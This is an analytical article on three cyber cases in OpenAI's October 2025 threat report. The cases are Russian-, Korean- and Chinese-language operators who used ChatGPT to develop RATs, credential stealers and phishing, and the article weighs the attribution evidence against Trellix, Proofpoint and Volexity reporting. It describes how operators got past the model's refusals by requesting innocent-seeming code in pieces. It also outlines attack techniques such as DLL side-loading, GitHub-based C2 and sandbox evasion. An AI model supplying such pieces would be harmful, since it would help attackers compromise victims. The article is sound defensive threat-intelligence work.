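# The Russian, Korean and Chinese malware and phishing cases in OpenAI's October 2025 threat report

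## OpenAI's October 2025 report and its three cyber cases

On 7 October 2025, OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a threat report that describes attackers the company has found so that other defenders can look for them. Three of its case studies concern people who used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to work on malware (software that harms or spies on a computer's owner) and phishing (messages that trick the reader into opening a file or giving up a password). One set of accounts belonged to a Russian-speaking malware developer, another to operators who wrote in Korean, and the third to operators who wrote in Chinese and whose work overlapped with that of a known espionage group. OpenAI banned all of these accounts.

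The report is part of a series that began on 14 February 2024 with OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). At that time, OpenAI worked with Microsoft to close the accounts of five state-affiliated hacking groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), published that October, reported more than 20 operations disrupted since January. By October 2025 the total since the start of the series had passed 40 networks. These totals include scammers and propagandists as well as hackers, so they do not show how common malware work is on ChatGPT. The series has continued with OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) in February 2026 and write-ups of single cases later that year.

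Malware and phishing take up 12 of the October 2025 report's 37 pages. The rest covers scam centers, surveillance proposals from people with apparent links to Chinese government bodies, and covert influence operations.

### How an attack of this kind runs

Most attacks of the kind these accounts were preparing start with an email. The attacker picks someone with access to useful information, such as a bank analyst who follows the chip industry, and writes to that person posing as a colleague or a conference organizer. Security researchers call this spear phishing when the message is written for a particular person or small group. The email carries an attachment or a link, and the target opens what looks like a document.

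A harmless document may well appear on the screen while the malware installs itself. The malware is often a backdoor, which gives the attacker a hidden way back into the computer. A remote-access trojan, or RAT, lets the attacker control the infected machine from a distance, for example to view the screen, copy files or run programs. Many programs fit both descriptions. HealthKick and GOVERSHELL, which appear in the research on the China-linked group, are backdoors.

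Malware contacts a server or online service that the attacker controls to receive instructions and send back what it has found. The servers and channels that carry this traffic are called command and control, or C2. Attackers work hard to make C2 traffic look like ordinary web browsing, because a company that notices the traffic can cut it off. They also use obfuscation, which means rewriting or scrambling the malware's code so that antivirus programs do not recognize it.

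A credential stealer then collects saved passwords, data from cryptocurrency wallets, and login cookies, the small files a website uses to recognize a browser that has already signed in. With a stolen password or cookie, the attacker may be able to enter the victim's email and send deceptive messages to the victim's colleagues from the victim's real address.

OpenAI's own staff have been targets of such emails. In 2024 a group that researchers call SweetSpecter, which OpenAI suspects is based in China, emailed employees while posing as a ChatGPT user who needed support. Opening the attachment would have displayed a list of what looked like ChatGPT error messages and started a RAT in the background. OpenAI reported that its security controls stopped the emails before they reached corporate inboxes.

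A language model can help with nearly every step of this process. It can draft the email, translate it into good Japanese, or find the bug in code that won't run. The attackers still have to send the email and operate the malware themselves.

### The three sets of accounts

Security firms had studied activity that resembles two of the three cases. Trellix's *The Coordinated Embassy Hunt* (2025) describes a spear phishing campaign against embassies in Seoul, which Trellix connects to North Korea. Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips* (2025) describes Chinese espionage against Taiwan's semiconductor industry by groups including UNK_DropPitch. (Proofpoint gives the prefix UNK_ to clusters of activity that it has not watched for long enough to assign a permanent number.) Volexity tracks an overlapping but separately defined group as UTA0388. Malpedia, a catalog of malware and the groups behind it, dates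 Volexity's report, *APT Meets GPT* by Callum Roxan, Killian Raimbaud and Steven Adair, to 8 October 2025. That is a day after OpenAI's report, which already refers to Volexity's work, so OpenAI had probably seen the findings in advance.

The last column of the table concerns attribution, the judgment of who is behind an operation.

| Language | Probable actor | Main uses of ChatGPT | Overlapping outside reporting | OpenAI's confidence about identity |
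|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | A malware developer with apparent ties to Russian-speaking criminal groups | Writing and debugging parts of a RAT, credential stealers and features to evade detection | OpenAI cites none | Assesses that one Russian-language operator ran several accounts; names no person or group |
| Korean | Operators whose activity resembles that of North Korean groups | Malware and C2 development, credential theft scripts, phishing drafts, browser and macOS extensions | Trellix, on the embassy campaign | Finds the evidence consistent with North Korean actors; makes no attribution of its own |
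| Chinese | UTA0388, a China-linked espionage group | Phishing emails in several languages; debugging and modifying malware | Proofpoint on UNK_DropPitch; Volexity on UTA0388 | Reports overlap with both groups and "hallmarks" of work for Chinese intelligence |

OpenAI does not rate its confidence as low, medium or high in any of the three cases, though many security firms use such ratings. Readers have to infer OpenAI's confidence from verbs such as "appear" and "assess" and from the evidence.

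### What OpenAI can see

In its 2024 report, OpenAI placed most abuse of its models in an "intermediate phase", when attackers already have internet access and email addresses but have not yet released finished malware or posts. OpenAI's knowledge is limited to the same phase. It has the prompts users typed, the outputs they received, and account data such as registration email addresses and hours of activity. Email providers and hosting firms know more about the preparations, and the victims and their security firms know more about the attack.

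An investigation can begin inside OpenAI or with a tip from outside. In the SweetSpecter case, an outside security team told OpenAI about the emails. Investigators examined the infrastructure behind them and found ChatGPT accounts using the same infrastructure for scripting and research into software vulnerabilities. For the first report in the series, Microsoft identified activity on servers it associated with known groups and passed the information to OpenAI. OpenAI does not disclose how it first noticed the three sets of accounts in the October 2025 report. Its investigators do part of the sorting with the company's own models, which in 2024 translated, categorized and summarized attackers' conversations.

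The investigators then compare their findings with other people's, and the matches vary in strength. OpenAI says that at least one email address used to register the Chinese-language accounts had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The Korean-language case rests on technical indicators that overlap with Trellix's, and on language, themes and working hours. Language and working hours are weak evidence of a North Korean link, because many people with no connection to North Korea write in Korean during the Asian working day. In the Russian-language case, the operators linked themselves to crime by posting evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for criminals.

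Once OpenAI is satisfied, it disables the accounts and shares indicators with industry partners. Indicators are traces, such as an email address or a file's fingerprint, that other companies can search for in their own systems.

OpenAI admits that it is mostly guessing about off-platform activity, meaning what users do with an output after it leaves ChatGPT. It writes that the Russian-speaking developer "likely assembled" pieces of code into working malware, but that it cannot independently verify any off-platform activity in that case. The Chinese-language operators looked into automating their phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, but OpenAI could not confirm whether they did.

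OpenAI also does not say how many prompts or victims any of the three cases involved, and the closest it comes to counting accounts is "a small number" in the Russian-language case. It does not name the models that the accounts used or date the activity. The same report is far more exact about a Russian influence operation, and even states that its main account on X had 172 followers. Follower counts are public, but nobody outside the attackers' circle has a full list of infected computers, so the missing victim counts are no sign that the operations failed.

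### Headings, gray zone and categories

Each of the three cyber case studies has four headings: actor, behavior, completions and impact. OpenAI adapted the scheme from Graphika, a firm that studies online influence campaigns and sorts them by actor, behavior and content. OpenAI replaced "content" with "completions", meaning the text or code that a model returns. The behavior and completions headings cover much of the same material. In the Korean-language case, for instance, scripts for accessing browser passwords appear under both. By August 2026, OpenAI had replaced these two headings with a cleaner division between "AI activity" and "non-AI activity", as in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

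In the three cyber cases, the "Impact" section covers the account bans, the sharing of indicators, and a verdict on whether the model gave the attackers a novel capability, by which OpenAI means one they could not have got from public resources. The heading can mislead newcomers, who would expect the section to describe harm to victims. The verdict on the Russian-speaking developer repeats, nearly word for word, the one on SweetSpecter a year earlier.

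Many of the accounts' requests fall into what OpenAI calls the gray zone, meaning they could be innocent or abusive depending on who makes them and why. OpenAI lists translating texts, modifying code and creating a website as examples. The Korean-language accounts also asked for a sample privacy policy for Apple's App Store and help converting a Chrome extension to run in Safari. An honest app developer might want both, and such requests, taken alone, give a model no grounds to refuse.

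For that reason OpenAI relies on two checks. The models refuse plainly malicious requests, and investigators look for patterns across an account's history. These operators got useful code past the first check by asking for it in pieces that each had a legitimate use, but investigators caught them through the second. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) said that the safeguards had blocked direct malicious requests in all cases. The summary in OpenAI's report supports that in general terms, but only the Russian-language case study describes any refusals, including refusals to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and keyloggers (programs that record what a person types).

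In the Russian-language and Chinese-language cases, OpenAI also sorts the requests into "LLM ATT&CK" categories, where LLM stands for large language model. The name alludes to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of real attackers' tactics and techniques that many security teams use as a common vocabulary. In February 2024, Microsoft published a post in collaboration with OpenAI that proposed additions to the catalog for attackers who use language models. The nine additions listed in its appendix include "LLM-supported social engineering", which covers help with translation and manipulative messages, and "LLM-optimized payload crafting", which covers help creating and refining the malicious code that an attack delivers.

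OpenAI's October 2025 report applies the scheme loosely. Only two of its six labels, payload crafting and the evasion of anomaly detection, match Microsoft's list exactly. Others are similar, but "LLM Guided Infrastructure Profiling" has no counterpart in Microsoft's appendix, and the requests OpenAI files under it are mostly about building C2 infrastructure rather than profiling. The Korean-language case has no such labels. The labels are a fair guide to the stage of an attack at which a request would have been useful, but they do not measure how much the answer helped.

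### Two readings

OpenAI believes ChatGPT made its banned users more efficient but gave them no novel capability. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025), the announcement that came with the report, describes attackers who "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster".

Others argue that fluency, speed and automation matter even when no technique is new, because they can help a group reach more people with more convincing messages. Volexity, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), judged with medium confidence that UTA0388 used automation, whether a language model or something else, to generate and send phishing emails with "little to no human oversight in some cases".

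## The Russian-speaking criminals and the Korean-language operators

### The Russian-language developer

Nearly everything public about the Russian-speaking developer comes from OpenAI. OpenAI believes one person ran all of the accounts, connecting through proxies (relay servers that hide a user's location) and short-lived rented servers. It does not explain why it thinks there was only one person, and it refers in different places to a single operator, to "actors" and to an affiliation with criminal "groups".

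The posts in the criminals' Telegram channel are good evidence that the developer wanted criminals' attention. But OpenAI does not describe the posts, so readers cannot tell whether they contained stolen data, an advertisement or a boast. The channel also does not show which country the developer was in, because criminals across the former Soviet Union work in Russian. OpenAI never places the developer in Russia.

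Most of the requests concerned what malware does once it has reached a victim's computer. For the RAT, the developer wanted code to stream video and imitate keyboard and mouse input. Other requests were for code to steal passwords and cookies from browsers, search cryptocurrency wallet files, and monitor or replace the contents of the clipboard. Clipboard replacement is an old way to steal cryptocurrency. People usually copy and paste wallet addresses because they are long, and the malware replaces the copied address with the thief's. A Telegram bot would send out the stolen data.

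The developer also asked for help hiding malware from antivirus programs, including with "crypters", which repackage it to change its fingerprint. Other requests were about getting past the warnings Windows shows before it runs a downloaded file, and about C2 infrastructure, mainly the relays and tunnels that carry traffic between infected machines and the attacker. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, and the developer asked instead for components that also have innocent uses.

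The developer seems to have used ChatGPT much as other programmers do, for both hard problems and chores. Many of these prompts required deep knowledge of Windows and long rounds of debugging. Others were for tasks such as generating passwords in bulk or scripting job applications, though OpenAI does not explain what the applications were for. In its subtitle for the case, OpenAI calls the work "vibe-coding", a term for letting a model write software from plain-language descriptions. That seems inconsistent with its own account of the prompts, many of which a beginner could not have written.

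OpenAI's best evidence of serious intent is that the developer returned to the same code in conversation after conversation. OpenAI therefore judged that this was ongoing development rather than occasional testing. The inference is reasonable, because someone who returns with the same program and a new fault has presumably been running it in between, and merely finding out whether a chatbot will write malware takes only one request. But this evidence only supports the claim that the developer was building something, not that the malware infected anyone.

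No security firm seems to have published a follow-up on this developer in 2026. OpenAI didn't name the malware or publish a sample, so outside researchers would have trouble recognizing it.

### ScopeCreep, four months earlier

OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (June 2025) describes a similar Russian-speaking developer, who hid Windows malware in a fake copy of Crosshair-X, a program that draws an aiming mark on the screen for video game players. People who downloaded the fake from a public code repository got malware that could steal their credentials and login sessions. The malware was also meant to alert the attacker on Telegram to each new infection.

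The ScopeCreep actor was much more careful with accounts than the developer in the October report, who kept working on one codebase from a few accounts and must have left a longer record in each. The ScopeCreep actor signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, and then abandoned it. Each account would therefore contain only a short, fairly ordinary programming question, for instance about a web request that kept failing. OpenAI found the activity through what it calls its "scaled cyber abuse detection process", but it does not explain how it connected the accounts.

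OpenAI also knew more about what happened to ScopeCreep outside ChatGPT. It worked with the company hosting the repository to take the fake program down. Samples had appeared on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning, so the malware had probably reached some computers. OpenAI saw no evidence that it had spread widely. OpenAI argued that the actor had exposed the operation early by using ChatGPT to speed up the work. The October case study doesn't include comparable information about distribution.

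OpenAI does not connect the two developers. Both wrote in Russian, built credential-stealing malware for Windows and used Telegram, but many criminals fit that description.

### The Korean-language accounts

The Korean-language accounts were organized more like ScopeCreep's. OpenAI found that the operators appeared to use each account for a single job, such as converting Chrome extensions for Safari, setting up private network connections on Windows servers, or developing extensions for Finder, the Mac file browser. Many of the accounts were active only in narrow time windows.

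OpenAI calls these "structured workflows" but does not estimate how many people were involved. A team of specialists on a fixed schedule could produce this pattern, as could one cautious person who kept tasks separate.

The Korean-language operators drafted phishing messages in Korean, many of which were about cryptocurrency and imitated government bodies or financial companies. They also worked on copies of reCAPTCHA, the test that checks whether visitors are human, because a false login page looks more convincing with one. They generated and debugged scripts to extract saved passwords, cookies and encryption keys from the Chrome and Edge browsers, and looked for help with code that interacts with cryptocurrency wallets. They also explored ways to run programs in a computer's memory, which leaves fewer traces on its disk.

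The purpose of the macOS work is unclear, and OpenAI does not say that the browser extensions were malicious. An extension can see much of what its user does online, so a thief would have reason to build one, and a Safari version would extend the theft to Mac users.

OpenAI does not list the indicators that overlap with the embassy campaign Trellix described in August 2025, so outsiders cannot check the match. But the accounts experimented with cloud storage and the code-sharing site GitHub, which the embassy attackers also relied on. OpenAI suggested that the same people might have used ChatGPT while preparing to deliver their malware through such services. It found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in Trellix's study.

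The phishing drafts are a poorer match. The embassy attackers wrote to diplomats about meetings and receptions, and none of the emails Trellix lists is about cryptocurrency. If the same group was behind both, it was probably also using ChatGPT for other work.

### The embassy campaign

The targets Trellix described were foreign embassies in Seoul, most of them European, and a few foreign ministries. OpenAI calls them "South Korean diplomatic missions", which would normally mean South Korea's own embassies abroad.

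Trellix counted at least 19 spear phishing emails between 6 March and 28 July 2025, when its data ends. The first offered a Central European embassy a gas safety inspection, and Trellix thinks it was a test. On 18 March the attackers sent invitations to a lunch with the United Nations Command, the multinational military command in South Korea. In May they posed as protocol staff at the US Embassy and invited other countries' diplomats to an Independence Day party. A week later they posed as the managing editor of a *Diplomacy Journal* and requested interviews with ambassadors. They sent several of the emails between six and nine in the morning, Korean time, so that they would be waiting when staff arrived.

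The attackers had also prepared at least 54 harmless decoy documents in languages including Korean, English, Persian, Arabic, French and Russian. More than 40% imitated official letters, diplomatic notes or formal announcements. Another was an admission form for an international school in Seoul, perhaps intended for a diplomat with children.

The malware came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners have difficulty inspecting. The email supplied the password, as though for confidentiality. The archive contained a Windows shortcut disguised as a PDF. Opening it started a script that eventually installed a variant of XenoRAT, which can log keystrokes, take screenshots and switch on the webcam and microphone. The Record's *North Korea-linked hackers target embassies in Seoul in new espionage campaign* noted that XenoRAT is open source. Anyone can obtain it, so its presence alone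 does not identify an attacker.

The attackers used GitHub as the C2 channel. They had at least two accounts with 15 private repositories between them, and they often named the repositories after the themes of their decoys. Scripts on an infected computer uploaded information about the machine to a repository and checked a text file there for the location of the RAT. The attackers could change what infected computers downloaded by editing that file, and Trellix saw signs that they had updated it several times within an hour. Many organizations use GitHub for ordinary software work, so the traffic attracted little attention.

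### Kimsuky or China?

Trellix attributes the campaign to Kimsuky, also called APT43, a North Korean espionage group active since at least 2012. The United States and its Pacific allies imposed sanctions on the group in 2023. Some of the servers in the embassy campaign matched servers that researchers had already connected to Kimsuky. The XenoRAT variant was consistent with MoonPeak, a malware family that other researchers attribute to North Korean actors. One sender address had also appeared repeatedly in North Korea-linked phishing during 2024. Diplomats in Seoul are also obvious targets for North Korea, although other governments would want to spy on them too.

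The attackers' working hours complicated this. Trellix found that 62% of the activity came from the UTC+8 time zone, which China uses, and 35.5% from UTC+9, which covers both Koreas. Trellix calls the 62% the "vast majority", which overstates it. The attackers worked office hours from Monday to Friday. They stopped during two Chinese holidays, Qingming in early April and the Labor Day break in early May, but their pauses matched North and South Korean holidays much less well.

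Trellix considered three explanations. North Koreans might have been working from China, as they often do, according to US indictments. A Chinese group might have been imitating Kimsuky. Or the two countries might have cooperated, with Chinese resources serving North Korean intelligence. Trellix concluded that the group was Kimsuky and the sponsor was North Korea. Its medium confidence rating applies only to its further judgment that the operators worked from China or were "culturally Chinese".

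The holiday evidence for China is weaker than it first appears. Trellix describes the Qingming pause, from 4 to 6 April 2025, as a perfect three-day gap, but two of those days were a weekend. The Labor Day break is more informative because it included three weekdays, but 1 May is also a workers' holiday in both Koreas. The time zone evidence is inconclusive too, since anyone can change a computer's clock settings and the attackers rented at least one server in Seoul. The server evidence for Kimsuky seems stronger to me than the holiday evidence for China, though the two are compatible.

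### How the operators became "North Korean hackers"

OpenAI was more cautious than Trellix and made no attribution of its own. It noted that it blocks access from North Korea, so any North Korean operators would have had to disguise their location or work from another country.

Much of the press coverage dropped this caution. The Hacker News (2025) wrote that the activity "originated from North Korea". ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Suspends Accounts of Russian, North Korean, and Chinese Hackers* (2025), a notice from Thailand's national cyber response team, said the group was "traced to North Korea". eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Blocks Global Hackers Misusing ChatGPT for Cyberattacks* described efforts "originating from Russia, North Korea, and China", which also placed the Russian speaker in Russia. SiliconANGLE kept OpenAI's wording, "Korean-language operators".

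OpenAI's evidence supports the label "North Korean hackers" only if the ChatGPT users were also the embassy attackers and Trellix was right to name Kimsuky. OpenAI reported only an overlap with the embassy attacks and did not vouch for Trellix's attribution. "Originated from North Korea" is a further claim about location, and Trellix thought the embassy attackers were probably in China. North Korea may have been the sponsor, as the headlines implied, but OpenAI had not established that.

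News coverage of the embassy study was also imprecise. The Record reported that the campaign had targeted at least 19 embassies and foreign ministries, but Trellix had counted 19 emails.

### Kimsuky in 2026

Later research has strengthened the case that North Koreans were behind the embassy campaign, though it does not settle who held the ChatGPT accounts. Paganini (2026), in *Phishing LNK files and GitHub C2 power new DPRK cyber attacks*, reported the security firm Fortinet's finding that North Korea-linked attackers were still using GitHub for C2 against South Korean targets. In August 2026 Genians, a South Korean security firm, published a study of Kimsuky attacks that used GitHub in the same way and still targeted foreign embassies, among others. The final malware was now AsyncRAT, another RAT, but the scripts named their files of stolen system information in the same distinctive format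 that Trellix had recorded a year earlier. That suggests a shared toolkit, although another group could have copied the format from Trellix's published research.

Genians also obtained logs from infrastructure the attackers had been using to develop and test malware. Keystrokes in the logs contained North Korean spellings. For example, the typist wrote the Korean word for a website as "ssaiteu", which is "saiteu" in the South. The typist corrected other mistakes but kept such spellings, so they were probably habits. The same operators used a Chinese-language edition of WPS Office, a Chinese alternative to Microsoft Office.

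This combination fits Trellix's idea of North Koreans working from China, and it makes a Chinese group imitating Kimsuky less likely. It does not rule out "culturally Chinese" operators, because ethnic Koreans in China follow spelling rules close to North Korea's.

The logs also recorded someone typing a question in Korean about turning off a reporting feature in Microsoft's antivirus software, translating it into English with Google Translate, and pasting the translation into ChatGPT. The accounts in OpenAI's report wrote mainly in Korean, and Genians does not connect this user to them.

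Enki White Hat's *Inside Kimsuky's Abuse of Legitimate Remote Control Tools Across Northeast Asia*, also from August 2026, describes another apparent parallel to OpenAI's case, a Kimsuky extension for Chrome that steals Gmail data. Enki, a South Korean security firm, suspected that a generative model had written the code because it had detailed Korean comments and emoji throughout. The Korean-language accounts had also worked on Chrome extensions, but nothing ties this one to them, and comments and emoji are weak evidence that a model wrote the code.

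In September Genians reported its first sign of Kimsuky using an AI coding agent, a program that can do programming tasks with little supervision. According to The Korea Times' *NK hacking group Kimsuky used AI coding agents to create decoys* (2026), Genians had analyzed 13 malicious files from the previous month. Some of the decoy PDFs listed opencode, an open-source agent, as the software that created them.

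By October the campaign had reached Ukraine. Genians' *Kimsuky's Operation GitPower Targeting Ukraine Behind the Front Lines of Russia's War* describes emails to Ukrainian experts on diplomacy and security, whose work is relevant to the war, in which North Korean troops have fought for Russia. Antoniuk's *North Korean hackers target Ukrainian experts for possible intelligence on Russia's war* (2026) reports that one invitation to a conference in Seoul contained no malicious link or attachment at first. The attackers waited for a reply before sending anything further. Genians said most of the attacks it observed had failed.

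Account bans may matter less to Kimsuky in future if the group runs language models on its own machines, since it would then send no prompts to OpenAI and need no OpenAI account. In its August study, Genians found traces of three programs for running models this way, and judged that the group was still learning to build such models into its operations.

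## The China-linked phishing group tracked as UNK_DropPitch and UTA0388

### The investment firm

For months before OpenAI's report, outside researchers had been tracking the group that probably ran the Chinese-language accounts. Proofpoint was the first to describe it, in July 2025, under the name UNK_DropPitch. In April and May 2025, the group wrote to analysts at several large investment banks who covered Taiwanese semiconductor and technology companies, claiming to represent a fictitious investment firm that wanted to work with them.

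One email from late April contained a link to what looked like a PDF. The link downloaded an archive with two files, a genuine program and HealthKick, a malicious library (a file of code that a program loads when it starts). Opening the program loaded HealthKick in place of the real library. Researchers call this DLL side-loading, and it is popular with attackers because the program the victim opens is harmless.

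HealthKick was a simple backdoor that ran the attackers' commands and returned the results. A scheduled task whose name suggested a system health check restarted it every five minutes. Its traffic imitated the encrypted connections that web browsers use, but its only protection was basic scrambling with a fixed key. The code checked for the imitation twice, and Proofpoint could not tell whether this was intentional.

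In late May, the group sent a cruder program, which treated its own server's greeting as a command and returned an error. The operators also made typing mistakes, so Proofpoint concluded that they were probably entering commands by hand. If a computer looked interesting, they installed Intel Endpoint Management Assistant, a legitimate tool for managing computers remotely. Proofpoint does not say whose computers these were, and researchers sometimes run malware on purpose to watch its operators, so these observations do not prove that the group got into a bank.

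Some of the group's servers, rented from a Russian hosting company, had names that referred to Elliot Alderson, the hacker in the television series *Mr. Robot*. Proofpoint looked for similar names and found more servers, several of which the group had used in June against American academics and think tanks.

The servers also provided some evidence of a Chinese connection. Two ran a VPN program that Chinese groups often use, but it is open source, like XenoRAT. Another had a digital certificate that researchers had previously found on servers controlling Chinese state-sponsored malware. The certificate is stronger evidence, although Proofpoint could not determine whether the groups shared malware or only a server supplier.

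### Who attacked the chip companies

Proofpoint's report on the semiconductor industry describes several groups. UNK_DropPitch wrote to bank analysts, who can know a good deal about chip companies without working for them. Taiwan's chip manufacturers were mainly the targets of another group, UNK_FistBump. It posed as a graduate student looking for work and wrote to recruiters at companies that make, package and test chips, using Taiwanese university email accounts it had probably broken into. A third group, UNK_SparkyCarp, tried to steal login details from one Taiwanese chip company.

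*Tall Tales*, a 2026 study by Brown, Scott and colleagues from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, also blurs this distinction by saying that UNK_DropPitch had targeted individuals in Taiwan's semiconductor industry. OpenAI refers to "Taiwan's semiconductor sector", which is broad enough to include the analysts. OpenAI may also have seen drafts addressed to chip companies, since it mentions emails to vendors and industry associations, but it does not name any recipients.

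### Invented researchers

Volexity published its findings on the group, which it tracks as UTA0388, on 8 October 2025. According to the summary in OffSeq's *APT Meets GPT* (2025), Volexity observed dozens of spear phishing campaigns over three months against targets in North America, Asia and Europe, with emails in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* reported that the group sent as many as 26 phishing emails within three days.

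The senders claimed to be senior researchers and analysts at invented organizations with believable names. Truesec, a security firm, noted in *Chinese Cyber Espionage Group Leverage ChatGPT* that some emails gave obviously fake addresses and phone numbers. It added that such mistakes are much harder to notice when the address is in an unfamiliar country.

In UTA0388's earliest campaigns, the first email contained the link to the malware. The group later moved to what Volexity calls rapport-building phishing, in which the attacker starts a harmless correspondence and sends the link only after gaining some trust. According to *Attacking Asia with AI*, an analysis by the Taiwanese security company CyCraft, this makes the target more likely to open the file and lets the attackers keep their servers hidden until later. An opening email with no link or attachment also gives a spam filter much less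 to detect.

The technique is too common to identify a group. Proofpoint saw another China-aligned group, UNK_ColtCentury, send harmless opening emails to legal staff at a Taiwanese chip organization in October 2024. *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) describes a similar campaign from July 2026, in which a group called TA419 impersonated a former White House official and invited AI experts to join a fictitious advisory committee. It sent a link to a fake login page only to people who replied. Greig's article does not connect TA419 to UTA0388.

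The Hacker News reported that UTA0388 sent its emails from Proton Mail, Outlook and Gmail accounts and kept its malware on services such as OneDrive and Netlify. Few organizations can block all of these, because their own staff and contacts use them. Volexity inferred that some of the emails were sent with little human oversight, but the typing mistakes that Proofpoint saw came later, after the malware was running.

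Volexity linked the group to China by its interest in Taiwan and traces of Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, on the systems where the malware was developed. The group's link to UNK_DropPitch is firmer, because three server addresses and two domain names that CyCraft lists for UTA0388 also appear in Proofpoint's list from July. This overlap is strong evidence that the two companies were tracking much of the same operation, though they defined its scope separately.

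### Five versions of GOVERSHELL

Volexity calls the group's backdoor GOVERSHELL. The Hacker News describes GOVERSHELL as the successor to HealthKick but also lists HealthKick as the first of GOVERSHELL's five variants. The group wrote HealthKick in C++ and then switched to the Go programming language. The dates below are when researchers first observed each variant, so the group may have finished some earlier.

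| Variant | First observed | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| HealthKick | April 2025 | The starting point: ran commands through the basic Windows command prompt and lightly scrambled its traffic |
| TE32 | June 2025 | Ran commands through PowerShell, a more powerful Windows tool, and used proper encryption |
| TE64 | Early July 2025 | Checked its server periodically for orders, using ordinary secure web requests; could also report system details |
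| WebSocket | Mid-July 2025 | Used a connection that stays open in both directions, with a queue of tasks; included an "update" command that did nothing |
| Beacon | September 2025 | Returned to periodic web requests, with intervals that the operators could adjust and randomize |

The malware's basic function, letting the attackers run commands on someone else's computer, barely changed across the five versions from these five months. Most of the development work went into how it communicated. For example, contacting a server at random intervals makes the traffic harder to spot, because a program that contacts the same server exactly every five minutes stands out.

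CyCraft describes other ways the group hid its activity. Early versions of GOVERSHELL connected directly to a server's numerical address. From mid-2025 the group used domain names behind Cloudflare, a service that hides a server's real location, and some of the names imitated Microsoft and Apple. The malware also shut down the first time it ran and contacted its server only when a scheduled task started it again. Security products often test a suspicious file by opening it on an isolated machine, and a short test might not have detected the malware.

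### What the accounts asked ChatGPT for

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a separate page reproducing the case study from the October report, divides the accounts' work into phishing and software development.

The operators typically generated a short, polite phishing email posing as an academic, someone in industry or a conference organizer. They wrote in English, Japanese and Chinese, using both Simplified characters and the Traditional characters common in Taiwan. They then asked for small changes, such as a different tone, a particular region's vocabulary or a reference to a specific institution. They left implausible contact details in the signatures, so they seem to have cared more about whether the emails sounded right than whether the details would hold up if checked.

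For development, they asked for help writing and fixing Go programs that let a server send PowerShell commands to another computer. They wanted to encrypt the traffic and stop the program from crashing on large messages. They also asked for code to list running programs, shut down particular ones and find out which antivirus software was installed, and for simple ways to disguise the code, such as renaming functions.

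The operators asked for help installing nuclei and fscan, two free scanning tools, on rented Linux servers and saving the results. Security staff and attackers both use such scanners to find weaknesses in computer systems. OpenAI does not say what the operators scanned. The requests suggest they were at least considering ways into a network other than phishing.

OpenAI thought the questions about DeepSeek looked like exploratory work on a mass phishing system that would read web pages, compile a list of email addresses and write something likely to interest each person. CyCraft says that UTA0388 gathered addresses from organizations' websites, including former employees' addresses and example addresses that had never worked, and suspects partial automation. A careless version of the DeepSeek plan might make these mistakes, but so would an ordinary program that copies addresses from web pages.

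OpenAI judged the development work "technically competent but unsophisticated". As an example, it said the operators discussed the finer points of AES encryption with ChatGPT but then used a single fixed key. AES is a standard method that is strong as long as the key stays secret, but anyone who obtains a copy of malware built this way may be able to extract the key and read the traffic. OpenAI also lists requests for help with changing keys during a session, so the operators had at least heard of a safer approach. HealthKick had also used a fixed key, with weaker encryption.

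### How strong the links are

OpenAI says the accounts' activity "overlapped" with UNK_DropPitch and UTA0388, but does not say outright that the group ran them. The Hacker News did say so, referring to UTA0388's "use of OpenAI ChatGPT". This attribution is probably right, but the evidence for it is uneven.

The strongest link is the email address that was reportedly used both to register a ChatGPT account and to send phishing messages. OpenAI's use of "reportedly" suggests that the company relied on someone else's findings. It does not publish the address or explain how it connected the other accounts to that account.

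The code is the next best evidence. OpenAI found that details in some of the operators' Go programs overlapped with published descriptions of GOVERSHELL or HealthKick. GOVERSHELL is the closer match, since HealthKick was not written in Go. The requests for AES encryption, PowerShell commands and WebSocket connections fit the versions that appeared in June and July particularly well, but these are common features that many programmers might ask for. OpenAI does not say which details matched. It also does not date the requests, so readers cannot tell whether the operators asked for a feature before it appeared in the malware.

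The operators' own language adds little evidence, as in the Korean-language case. The languages of the phishing emails are slightly more useful. ChatGPT produced drafts in three of the five languages Volexity counted. OpenAI does not mention the other two, French and German, but it lists only examples, so the accounts may have produced drafts in those as well. The group could just as well have used another model or a translator for them.

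Each type of target is also weak evidence on its own, since several Chinese groups spy on Taiwan's chip industry or on American think tanks. Fewer spy on both. OpenAI added a third type of target, organizations associated with ethnic and political groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. China's government calls these groups the "five poisons", which Brown and colleagues list as Uyghurs, Tibetans, Falun Gong practitioners, supporters of Taiwanese independence and democracy activists. Proofpoint had not named any such organizations among UNK_DropPitch's targets.

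The code, language and targets together are reasonable evidence of the connection, and the email address makes the evidence strong for at least one account. Later articles that repeat the connection do not strengthen it. CyCraft writes that evidence "confirms" UTA0388's use of ChatGPT but offers no new account data.

### Uyghur and Tibetan targets

Citizen Lab's April 2026 study gave examples of the third category. Brown and colleagues worked with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) to investigate phishing against Chinese diaspora activists and journalists. Around July 2025, the World Uyghur Congress, an international advocacy organization, received an email from an "Amelia Chavez" of the Human Rights Research Institute. The investigators found no evidence that either existed. The email appeared to have a research report attached, but the attachment was actually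 a link to HealthKick.

A Tibetan activist received an almost identical email, with changes to the sender's supposed location and employer. Elsewhere in the study, Brown and colleagues identify the recipient as TibCERT, a coalition that helps Tibetan groups with digital security. The message contained three different names for its sender, which the researchers suggest may have come from an AI model.

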